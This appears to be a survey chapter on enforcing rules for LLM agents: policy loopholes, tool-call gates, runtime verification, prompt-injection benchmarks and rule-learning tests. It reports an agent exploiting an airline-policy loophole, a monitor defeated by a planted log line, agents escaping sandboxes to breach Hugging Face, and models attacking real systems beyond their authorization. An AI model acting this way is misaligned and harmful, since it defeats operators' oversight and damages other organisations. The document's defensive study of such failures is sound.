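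In the notation of the classical theory, the airline's constraint is the pair (change the flights, the ticket is basic economy). Upgrading the ticket makes the condition false, so the law then permits changing the flights. The designer could prevent this by using the condition "the airline originally sold the ticket as basic economy", but then the state has to include the original fare as well as the current one.

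A program could have found the problem beforehand by searching short sequences of calls for a way to change the flights on a ticket sold as basic economy. Six tools change the database, so there are only 36 ordered pairs to check, and the upgrade route is one of them because it uses the same tool twice. But someone would first have had to decide that this result was worth searching for.

Anthropic stopped the behaviour by rewording the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent modification by any route, direct or indirect. A designer can describe an unwanted outcome to a language model in prose and leave the model to recognise the routes that lead to it, which the programmers of the 1990s robots could not do. However, compliance is voluntary and covers only the routes the model recognises.

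### Listing the interface instead of the agent

A strong reply to the argument from enumeration is that a law only has to cover what the agent can do to the things it shares with others, not everything a model might think of. The agent can affect those things only through its tools. Suppose it has six tools that can change anything, and each accepts only arguments of a fixed type, such as a reservation number or a cabin class. The model may combine these tools in surprising ways, but it can't add new ones, and neither can a more capable model that replaces it. A few narrow tools make the law easier to write, as do the traffic lights that Moses and Tennenholtz suggested.

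*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tries this on the airline tasks. A language model translated the written policy into 16 rules for the six tools that change the database, and a program blocked any call that broke one of them. In a replay of 100 of the resulting conversations, no completed call violated the rules. The replay used the same 16 rules, so it shows that the program enforced them, but not that they captured the policy. In separate checks of whether they did, the rules gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests and would have blocked none of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's answer key.

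He and colleagues tested their verified plans on 207 tasks with four models. Every run followed the formal rules, compared with at most 93% for other methods, and the agents completed about 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative. Compliance was perfect because a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The plans help the agents finish their tasks because a blocked agent can look up another route, which restores some of the attainability that simple blocking loses. But He and colleagues verify a single agent's plan, whereas a useful law also has to allow for what other agents do in the meantime.

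Narrow tools can make up for an ambiguous policy. Cao also audited the benchmark's retail tasks and found two gaps in the written rules, but no agent could exploit either gap in any of the 114 tasks. For example, once an agent modifies an order, the order is no longer marked as pending, and the tools reject further changes. The retail policy is also simpler than the airline's, and Cao cautions that comparing two domains can't separate the effects of the policy from those of the tools.

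Narrow tools do not always make an agent less capable. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave such tools to agents that otherwise operate a computer through its screen, and most of the models became more accurate. However, these agents could still control the screen, and a designer would have to remove that control to close the interface.

Limiting an agent to a fixed set of tools can prevent it from completing its task. The office agent, for example, wrote a script to search old correspondence for three customers' missing email addresses. If it had only one tool for searching the accounts and one for sending email, those customers would not have received a reminder. A designer could add a tool for searching correspondence, but only if they foresaw the need for it.

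The email tool leaves another gap, because the recipient's address has a fixed form but the message is free text. An agent that negotiates by email can disclose a secret in any number of phrasings. Replacing the tool with one that sends only standard reminders would close the gap, but the agent could no longer negotiate. Even when every argument has a fixed form, the arguments may not be enough to check a call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 can't be checked from a call's arguments alone. For instance, checking whether the customer has agreed to a change requires the conversation.

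A general-purpose agent would need many narrow tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) notes that such agents mostly act through a browser, a command line or a Python interpreter, and replaces these with a large collection of task-specific tools. The agent finds the ones it needs with a search function. To catch two-step loopholes among a thousand tools, a designer would have to examine a million ordered pairs instead of the airline's 36, even before considering the different arguments each tool can take.

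If an agent has even one general-purpose tool, its possible actions cannot all be listed in advance. A tool that runs commands is a single entry in the list, and its argument is text. Because that text can be any program, a law that refers only to listed tools and argument types can allow or forbid the tool in certain states, but cannot distinguish a harmless script from a destructive one. With a browser, the effect of clicking "Confirm" depends on a website that somebody else controls. Developers are nevertheless moving towards tools like these. Stein estimates from download counts that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use over 16 months. The main cause was the growth of general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a computer or browser.

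A designer can partly avoid this problem by giving the agent a private workspace. The office agent could run any script there on a copy of the old correspondence, then send the reminders through a narrow tool outside the workspace. The law would then need to cover only that tool, provided nothing else connected the workspace to the outside world. This isolation is harder to arrange than it sounds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate, restricted environments had access to a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and make arbitrary internet requests, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

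## Checking each action instead of verifying the agent

A designer who cannot list everything an agent might do could still try to verify, before the agent runs, that it will never do one particular forbidden thing. There is a proof that no method can do this for every agent. The designer can instead check each action when the agent requests it, which is feasible and secures part of what a social law is meant to guarantee.

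### The halting problem in an agent's prompt

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) set out the proof in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. They call an agent safe if no input can make it produce a sequence of actions that violates a fixed set of permissions. They then ask whether there could be a perfect verifier, meaning a program that correctly determines, for every agent, whether it is safe.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. Suppose that a perfect verifier existed. For any M and w, somebody could write an agent with standing instructions to ignore all outside input, simulate M on w, and perform a forbidden deletion if and only if M stops. This agent is unsafe exactly when M stops, so checking it with the verifier would reveal whether M stops. The verifier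 would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

This assumes that an agent can simulate any program, and Shi and colleagues cite work showing that agents with external memory can. A real agent runs on a computer with finite memory, so a verifier could in principle check every possible configuration. In practice, there are far too many to check.

The theorem is about arbitrary agents, so a designer can still prove things about a particular one. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent whose only tool reads a calendar cannot delete anything. The theorem also covers ordinary software, yet engineers still verify programs, usually by writing them in a way that makes verification easy. Nobody writes a language model that way, so in practice a designer can prove very little about what the model will request.

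More importantly, the designer rarely needs to know whether M stops. Suppose a gate between the agent in the proof and its tools blocks the forbidden deletion. The agent requests the deletion only if M stops, and the gate then blocks it, so the files survive in either case. What the agent will attempt is undecidable, but the designer cares about what happens to the files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* builds this distinction into its definition of a security violation, which excludes prohibited actions that the gate blocks before execution.

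Shi and colleagues argue that step-by-step checks fail too. An agent might list the files in a folder, which is harmless, so that it can delete them later, and nobody can predict the deletion from the listing without simulating the agent's whole future. This is true, but the gate can permit the listing and still refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, without predicting it beforehand.

Shi and colleagues have a better argument about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in something the agent reads, such as a web page. They point out that no program can decide in general whether a given input will make an agent depart from its intended behaviour. A gate can avoid this question if the rule concerns the act itself, as with a ban on deleting files. This is harder if the rule is "do only what the user wants", because whether an email is lawful may then depend on why the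 agent is sending it.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterizes exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. As Basin (2012) summarizes the result, the policy must be a safety property of the sequence of actions. This means that the actions alone must determine whether a run complies, and a compliant run must not contain a violation at any point. A violation therefore happens at a specific action, which the gate has to refuse, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

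A rule might forbid an agent from sending anything out of the company after it reads the payroll file. Schneider represented such rules as automata, simple machines that move between a few states. The automaton for this rule needs two states. It starts in the one that allows outside messages and moves to the other when the agent reads the file, after which the gate blocks outside messages. The gate can control this combination of actions because it records what the agent has done, and it doesn't need to predict anything.

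A rule that the agent must eventually confirm every refund to the customer is different. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) explain in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that no finite part of a run can violate such a rule, because the confirmation may still come. Their system, ContrAgent, marks the duty as pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act, but it doesn't force the agent to comply.

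A designer can often replace such a duty with a safety property. Under the rule "Confirm each refund before making another," the gate can block a second refund until the agent confirms the first. But an agent with only one refund to make can still finish without confirming it, because the gate can't make the agent act. The gate also can't enforce a rule that the agent must reply within an hour, because it can't stop time from passing. A more powerful monitor could send the reply itself, but its designer would then have to program that reply, which is a small part of the agent's job.

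Checking other rules requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose an agent's reply must not depend on anybody's salary. To check this, one would need to know what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, which a single run does not show.

### Half of a useful law

A gate is well suited to one half of what a useful law must do, which is to keep agents from interfering with one another. The classical theory had to assume that agents would obey the law, but a gate can block forbidden actions even by agents not trusted to obey. A forbidden request returns an error message and leaves the shared folder or bank account unchanged.

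Checking each action works only if refusing one is harmless. If a blind robot on the fixed circuit is refused a move, it has to stop, and the robot behind hits it. Similarly, if an agent moves money with two calls, a withdrawal and a deposit, a gate that permits the first and refuses the second leaves the money withdrawn but not deposited. A designer can fix this by combining the two into one call. The gate also has to cover every agent that uses the shared resource. Otherwise, two agents with separate gates might each find the last meeting room free and both book it.

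Attainability, the other half, depends on every way a run could go, whereas a gate checks one request at a time in one run. Even a gate that refuses exactly the forbidden actions can leave agents stuck. Two agents that each need exclusive use of the same two folders may each lock one and wait for the other, like the two cars at the junction. Neither has done anything forbidden, so the gate doesn't intervene, and refusing more requests wouldn't free them.

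The difference also affects how designers can revise a law. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists safe tightening as an advantage of explicit policies, because permitting fewer actions never lets a correctly working gate admit something it previously excluded. But tightening can reduce attainability, since a new ban may remove an agent's last way to reach its goal. The gate ensures that other agents take only permitted actions, but a designer who wants both halves of the classical guarantee must still show beforehand that those actions are enough for agents to reach their goals.

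### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from several universities and companies, including Google and NVIDIA, makes the general case for relying on gates. It recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats a downloaded program. The operating system controls which files the program can open instead of assuming that the program is well-behaved.

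One reason to check each action instead of verifying the agent is that researchers have spent years training models to resist manipulation, first image classifiers and then language models, and persistent attackers have kept finding ways round the training. The other is that a security argument that assumes nothing about the model still holds when the model is replaced. It also holds whether a prohibited request comes from an attacker, an honest mistake or a goal of the model's own. The paper accepts that a well-behaved model makes gating easier, but argues that security must not rest on good behaviour alone.

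Three conditions must hold. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action affecting a protected resource passes through the gate, including indirect actions such as a request that another service makes on the agent's behalf. The second is that the policy is correct, since the gate will enforce bad rules too. The third is that the gate and everything it depends on, such as the operating system, are sound. The gate must withstand hostile input because the model may attack it.

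These conditions are hard to meet. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and classifies three as failures of complete mediation. In all eleven, information ended up where it should not have gone. A simple gate handles this poorly, because permission to read a file doesn't determine what the agent may do with the contents. The usual remedy is to label data by origin and track the labels as the data moves. But a language model mixes everything in its prompt, so at present the only safe assumption is that its output carries every label from its input. Before long, all the data carries every label, and the labels can no longer be used to tell one piece of data from another.

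The paper acknowledges that the second condition, a correct policy, is hard to guarantee. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive. As with "harmful", that varies with the context, and no formal policy language can express it. Ideally, the prose and the formal rules would give the same decision in every situation the agent could reach, but nobody can check this directly because the prose is ambiguous.

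A designer could have a second language model judge each request, since it can interpret a word like "sensitive". The paper objects that this guard would be as unpredictable as the agent it guards. Xiao and colleagues tested such a guard on customer-service tasks in seven domains. It correctly refused 98% of the forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones, compared with 91% without the guard. This result is for one guard on one benchmark, and other guards have done better.

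### From prose to rules

Most rules for agents start as prose. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2027) surveyed public software projects that keep a file of instructions for AI coding agents. In 90% of the projects, the file contained rules about order, such as not committing a change before running the tests. More than 40% had nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only when the agent is querying an official service. The paper doesn't report how many projects it analysed, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are. A rule about order is usually a safety property. A list of permitted tools can't express such a rule, but a gate with a memory can, once somebody has translated the prose into a form the gate can check.

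*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of the translation from written policy to rules. A language model reads the policy clause by clause and proposes rules. It does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that recur in most of the attempts. Each rule names some tools and a condition, which the model has to choose from a fixed list that a person prepared. The system uses no language model after that. An ordinary program checks the rules for defects, and the gate applies them using only tool results and what the user has said, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the user has agreed.

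For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the model proposed 79 candidate rules. The program repaired or rejected 29 of them because they could not have worked as intended:

- 11 applied to every tool, with no way to narrow them down
- 8 depended on information that the tool in question doesn't accept
- 5 required a step that no tool in the airline system can perform
- 5 demanded the customer's approval before the agent could even look something up

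The program also merged duplicates and dropped three unstable candidates, which left ten rules. Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks for a separate batch of candidates to find out what the checks contribute. Fourteen rules from that batch reached the gate, including eight that could never have functioned.

In the retail tasks, one defective rule would have stopped all work. The policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. The program now exempts such tools from the rule, but it checks rules one at a time, so it can pass two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair. The classical theory evaluates the whole law because attainability depends on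 the rules taken together.

The ten airline rules worked well by most measures. They cut the share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, as judged by a separate set of 16 hand-written rules. The drop is smaller if the policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes, because the starting figure is then 36.8%. The agent also completed more tasks, 47.6% with the rules against 39.2% without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the gain was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed on the same task two, three or four times. A forbidden change usually leaves a booking in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as a failure, so blocking the change gives the agent another chance to complete the task.

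A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. The compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a ban on using the flight-changing tool for any basic economy ticket. The same tool also changes the cabin, so the gate blocks the upgrade route that Claude Opus 4.5 found, but it does so by refusing an upgrade that the policy explicitly permits. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

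Recorded behaviour can expose some of these errors. In a telecom policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule was nearly the opposite of the instruction, but it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues realised something was wrong when they replayed old conversations through the gate and the rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded.

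*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each call an agent makes against a policy written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its gate allows a call if and only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every check runs without an error. The gate therefore refuses any action the policy doesn't mention, the reverse of the 1995 convention. Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has already looked up the order in question. Sankar and colleagues prove that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy.

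In tests on τ²-bench with five models of different sizes, agents without the gate made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Agents with the gate made none. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the prose policy into a formal one, which a language model drafted and people corrected. A language-model judge given the original policy still flagged 6.5% of the conversations in which the gate was on and explained its refusals. Some of these flags were mistakes, but others were based on requirements that the formal policy left out.

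### What gates cost in useful work

The next table compares four tests of gates. Each cell gives the figure without the gate, then the figure with it. The studies count forbidden acts differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Forbidden acts or attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Service procedures, Xiao and colleagues | 68% → 2% | 91% → 90% |
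| Airline, Yu and colleagues | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Slack, Yu and colleagues | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Seven applications, Sankar and colleagues | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

The gates work in all four tests. Their effect on the agent's usefulness ranges from an increase to the loss of most of it, and the quality of the gate explains little of this difference.

The Slack test comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. It has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one. At first, their compiler attached a rule about unknown recipients to tools that have no field called "recipient", so the rule never took effect there, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. They then added a repair that replaces the condition with a broader one, which requires the user to have named whatever the agent is about to act on. With this single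 change, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

The reason is that people using an agent in a workplace chat often want it to act on things it finds there. If a user asks for a summary of an article a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link the user never mentioned. The user never mentioned an attacker's link either, so the gate can't distinguish the two under this rule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no tuning of the rule will change that. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, by contrast, the user usually names the payee or has paid them before, and the same approach led to a loss of only about eight percentage points.

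The figure in the last row of the table is low because Sankar and colleagues allowed the agent to read records but not change them, so tasks that required a change mostly failed. In the telecom application, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The attack figures for the other applications therefore overstate what a gate would achieve if it also had to allow legitimate changes. Some attacks need no tool call, because the harm is in what the agent tells the user.

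Overall accuracy can hide how often a checker blocks legitimate tasks. FAVA, which Zhang and colleagues built after their survey, uses a language model to extract permissions and data flows from a task and a solver to check them against the policy. On 801 test cases, it made the right decision 90.5% of the time and blocked 98.9% of the violations, but it also blocked 69 of the 163 legitimate cases. On one benchmark, it blocked 54 of 56 legitimate tasks and still scored 84.4%. Refusing every request would have produced the same score, because most of the cases were violations. FAVA did much better on the other tests where the evidence was already labelled, which suggests that its weak point is extracting facts from prose.

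Xiao and colleagues got their much better result on procedures that already specify which checks must precede which actions. A competent agent can also satisfy these rules. If ContrAgent blocks a refund because the agent hasn't checked the policy, it gives that reason, and the agent can check the policy and try again. When they switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks that ended correctly stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, but fell from 94% to 45% with the rules only in the prompt.

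Explaining a refusal well recovers a little attainability. When Sankar and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken and gave a hint, the agents went on to complete 9.1% of the refused actions properly, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. In many of the other cases, there was nothing to recover because the policy prohibited the action altogether. They also used Lean to search for a small change that would make a refused call lawful, such as refunding to the original payment method. Of 252 refusals that changing an argument in the call might have fixed, the search found a provably lawful alternative for 88, typically in two milliseconds. They ran it only on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet received its suggestions. Of all these systems, this search still comes closest to providing the other half of a useful law, because it looks for something the agent may do.

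### A record the gate can trust

A gate that judges an action by earlier events needs an accurate record of them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) investigated whether existing records are good enough. They used MonPoly, an established program for checking sequences of events against logical formulas, to check thousands of recorded agent runs against five general rules. Each rule required earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destructive acts, removing protections, moving money, sending data out or changing settings.

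The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of those in STAC, a second collection, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a gate with these rules would not be usable, and they trace the problem to the data. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. The condition about earlier approval therefore never holds, and the rule flags every risky action, which a list of keywords could do. None of the collections records the time of an action, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "consent lapses after 24 hours".

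The missing approvals are specific to these attack collections and don't reflect agents in general. In the recorded conversations of τ-bench, where the policy requires confirmation, the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of runs, compared with 0.6% in STAC.

Rules that use the history did better where the record contained the information they needed. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "flag every transfer" with "flag a transfer to a payee who doesn't appear in the earlier account data". False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70% of successful attacks. That comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also clearly fell when they pooled runs from many models. Because they replayed old runs, these rates measure how often a rule would have fired, but not how an agent would have responded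 to a refusal.

The improved rule can also be bypassed, because it accepts a payee who appears in the record, and an attacker may have written part of that record. When Kekatos and colleagues added one suitably formatted line to the runs that the rule had flagged, it stopped flagging 94% of them. A similar rule about email recipients failed on 99%. The attack targets only the monitor, not the model. They then required the payee's details to come from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. This defeated every version of the planted line they tried, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms. It would not help against someone who can alter the directory or account history that the lookup uses, because the lookup would then return the false entry as a genuine result.

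## Capabilities the rule-maker does not know

A gate applies rules that somebody wrote for a particular kind of agent. Shoham and Tennenholtz write in their 1995 paper that "any system of laws must assume certain capabilities on the part of agents." For example, agents must be able to recognise garbage to follow the rule against littering, and robots must be able to sense their neighbours to follow Traffic Law 2.

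These examples concern the least an agent must be able to do, which is to tell when a rule applies and act on it. A law also depends on agents being unable to do harmful things that the rule-maker never thought to forbid. Traffic Law 1 has no clause against shoving other robots aside, because the robots in the model can only move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Shoham and Tennenholtz didn't need to discuss this second condition separately, because the designer's list of actions already limited what the robots could do.

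An engineer can check both assumptions for a simple robot by looking at its sensors and motors, but nobody can check the assumptions for a language model by inspecting it, so developers have to run tests. Tests from 2026 give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Whether an agent can tell when a rule applies

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the floor with a smart-home door lock that had no real door attached. A language model controlled the lock and received messages from other agents. It could read the state of the home, unlock the door or decline. The full policy had seven conditions. For example, the requesting agent needed a current permit for that door, and an approved device must have detected the resident within the last 30 seconds.

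In each of 60 test situations, one condition failed, so the correct response was to refuse. Zhan and colleagues presented each situation twice, once with a bare instruction to unlock the door and once with an unsupported claim that permission existed. They used four models that anyone can download, Gemma 31B, Qwen 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, and ran Gemma and Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These six configurations gave 720 episodes for each version of the rules. Another 60 situations met every condition.

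| Safeguard | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 1% |
| One-line rule | 91% | 4% |
| Full policy in prose | 25% | 17% |
| Second model checking each request | 18% | 9% |

With no rule, the agents carried out 627 of the 720 unauthorized requests. Nobody had told them about the policy, so they weren't disobeying it, but the result shows that a designer can't count on such agents to check on their own whether a request is authorized.

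The one-line rule was "Before unlocking, confirm that the resident is home." With it, the number of episodes in which agents unlocked the door rose to 654 of 720. The increase came entirely from Mistral Small, which went from unlocking the door in 46% of its episodes to 100%. The other five configurations improved by 2 to 14 percentage points, but all of them still unlocked the door in more than 80% of episodes. The rule was partly at fault, because in 432 episodes the problem was a defective permit, which the rule doesn't cover. But the agents must also have unlocked the door in at least 222 of the other 288 episodes, where the evidence that the resident was home was out of date or had no valid source.

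The full policy helped much more, but agents still made 183 wrongful unlocks. In 177 of them, the agent had first looked up the state of the home, so its prompt already contained the fact that should have stopped it. Many of the errors were near misses. Agents accepted 69% of values that differed from an approved one only in capitalization, such as "Phone" for "phone", and 33% of readings that were one or two seconds too old. A homeowner might accept some of these errors. Agents also accepted 14% of clearly wrong values, but nearly all of those errors came from Mistral Small, and four of the six configurations made none. The number of errors that remain under the full policy therefore varies a great deal between models, and a designer who tests a rule on one model learns little about whether another can follow it.

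An unsupported claim of permission could also lead a model to skip the check. With no rule, Mistral Small always read the home's state after a bare instruction and usually stopped without unlocking the door. When the message included a claim that permission existed, the model read the state in only 10 of 60 episodes and unlocked the door in 53.

The same models did far better when Zhan and colleagues asked them to translate prose rules for five household actions into a formal policy that an ordinary program could apply. Of the 30 translations, 28 passed the program's checks on the first attempt, and the other two passed after one round of feedback. Mistral Small got all five right, although it had unlocked the door in 88% of the unauthorized episodes with the full policy in its prompt. An agent can evidently formalize a rule correctly and still fail to apply it while acting. A designer can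 therefore use the model to translate rules at design time and have a program compare the values at run time. However, the prose rules in this test already named the relevant conditions, so they were easier to translate than most company policies.

Zhan and colleagues tested fairly small, compressed models because these can run in a home. They didn't test the proprietary models that many firms use, which may well apply written rules more reliably.

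### Learning a rule by watching others

Offices and care homes have unwritten rules that newcomers have to learn from other people. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn rules this way. A model controls a newcomer in a grid world laid out as a café, a clothing shop or a similar place, with five to nine other agents. One of 50 arbitrary rules applies, such as a ban on a certain exit or a requirement to queue in a zigzag. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red X that everyone can see.

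The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. Li and colleagues then test it in new episodes where the shortest route to its goal always breaks the rule. It succeeds if it completes its task without breaking the rule. In the familiar layout, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four smaller models succeeded in 3.3% at most. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks if violations are ignored, so the tasks themselves were not the obstacle.

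Human participants reached 88%, but that figure somewhat overstates typical human performance because it takes the best result among about four people for each rule. Opus 5 did worst on rules for sharing limited resources, such as who may take which seat, succeeding in only 30% of episodes. This weakness matters because social laws are meant to stop agents from interfering with one another.

The models learned mostly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and hardly at all from seeing others act without punishment. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this rule in 173 moves without penalty, but dropped it only when it was penalized itself. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on related exercises, which raised its success rate on unfamiliar rules from zero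 to at most 13.7%.

Shoham and Tennenholtz asked whether agents could converge on a law by trial and error. An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has to break a rule to discover it. That may be tolerable for a rule about queues, but not for a rule against deleting customer records.

Li and colleagues prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures by telling it the rule, which raised its success rate from 44.0% to 90.7%. It completed almost every task, so nearly all the remaining failures were rule violations. These rules were short and exact, and the model could see everything relevant on the grid, so an office agent with a long prose policy probably faces a harder test.

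### When a new model breaks through the ceiling

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes how quickly that ability grew. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much better defended network, in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

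*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network with a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, this network contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold for "a lot longer".

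Some features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the models found a way into a network that specialists had tried to build without one. Suppose a rule-maker had let agents do anything on their own machines, assuming they couldn't get any further. Tests with GPT-5.6 Sol would have supported that assumption, and an operator could have made it false by switching to a newer model.

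The size of the jump depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

The measured ability of agents also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual caps changes both this measurement and the apparent speed of progress. An operator who gives the same model more computing power than the testers did may therefore see abilities that never appeared in the tests.

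Forecasts don't help much either. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimates of how quickly models are advancing to longer hacking tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. A rule-maker planning a year ahead would have allowed for tasks nearly three times as long under the November estimate and almost six times as long under the February one.

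Developers face the same uncertainty about their own models. OpenAI has a "Critical" category for models that can, among other things, attack well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model belonged in that category.

### Incidents in real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and took place in seven runs. Anthropic found three by reviewing 141,006 runs and later found the fourth in runs that the original search had missed.

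Both assumptions failed in these incidents. The exercises relied on a ceiling on the models' capabilities, which should have kept them from reaching any real system. None of the instructions listed the systems the models were allowed to attack, perhaps because a closed network would not have needed such a list. The network turned out to be open, so the only protection left was the models' own ability to recognise a real target and leave it alone.

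The models used this ability badly. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of that evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An internal research model misread the evidence for a long time. It stopped when it realised that its targets were real, but in repeated runs from the same point it usually continued.

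Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the assigned task, and found no attempt at concealment. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

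OpenAI had a similar failure, which Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*, reported in July.

### Assuming the strongest plausible agent

A rule-maker who doesn't know the upper limit of agents' capabilities can assume it is high, because protections that hold against the strongest agent also hold against weaker ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this approach when it treats the model as untrusted.

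The drawback is that agents get very few permissions. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose suitable permissions from a standard list and the user can review them at installation. But people give agents new tasks mid-conversation, so the operator must either grant broad permissions in advance, which a strong agent could exploit, or work out new ones for each task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the second option necessary but lists turning a prose request into a reliable policy as an unsolved problem.

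The rule-maker should protect a shared system against the strongest agent that might attack it, while keeping the rules simple enough for the weakest agent that might have to follow them. If a frontier model and Mistral Small share a house, for example, only the frontier model may be able to follow a subtle rule about permits.

The word "plausible" also requires the rule-maker to set a limit on what the agent can do. An agent that can find unknown flaws in any well-defended system can presumably find them in the gate, which is also software. No gate would be secure against an unlimited attacker, so the rule-maker again has to estimate what models can do. AISI's specialists made such an estimate for Zero Energy and were wrong. A simpler gate has fewer places for a flaw, which is a good reason to keep it small, but assuming a strong agent doesn't reveal a flaw that nobody has noticed.

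### Verifying again after every change

Another reply is to let agents change but repeat the proof after each change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) applies this to agents that modify their own plans, building on an idea Gordon introduced in 1998. Each plan is a finite-state machine, like Schneider's automata. Before the agents start, a program searches every state they could jointly reach and checks that properties such as "never delete a user's file" hold. It repeats the check after each modification. If a property fails, the program produces an example of the failure, which guides the repair.

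Gordon illustrates this with two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and passes them to the second, which takes them to the lander. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Every further rover with two states doubles that number, so twenty more would bring it to about 12.6 million. Because of this exponential growth, repeating the check from scratch takes a lot of computation, which is especially a problem when agents must respond quickly.

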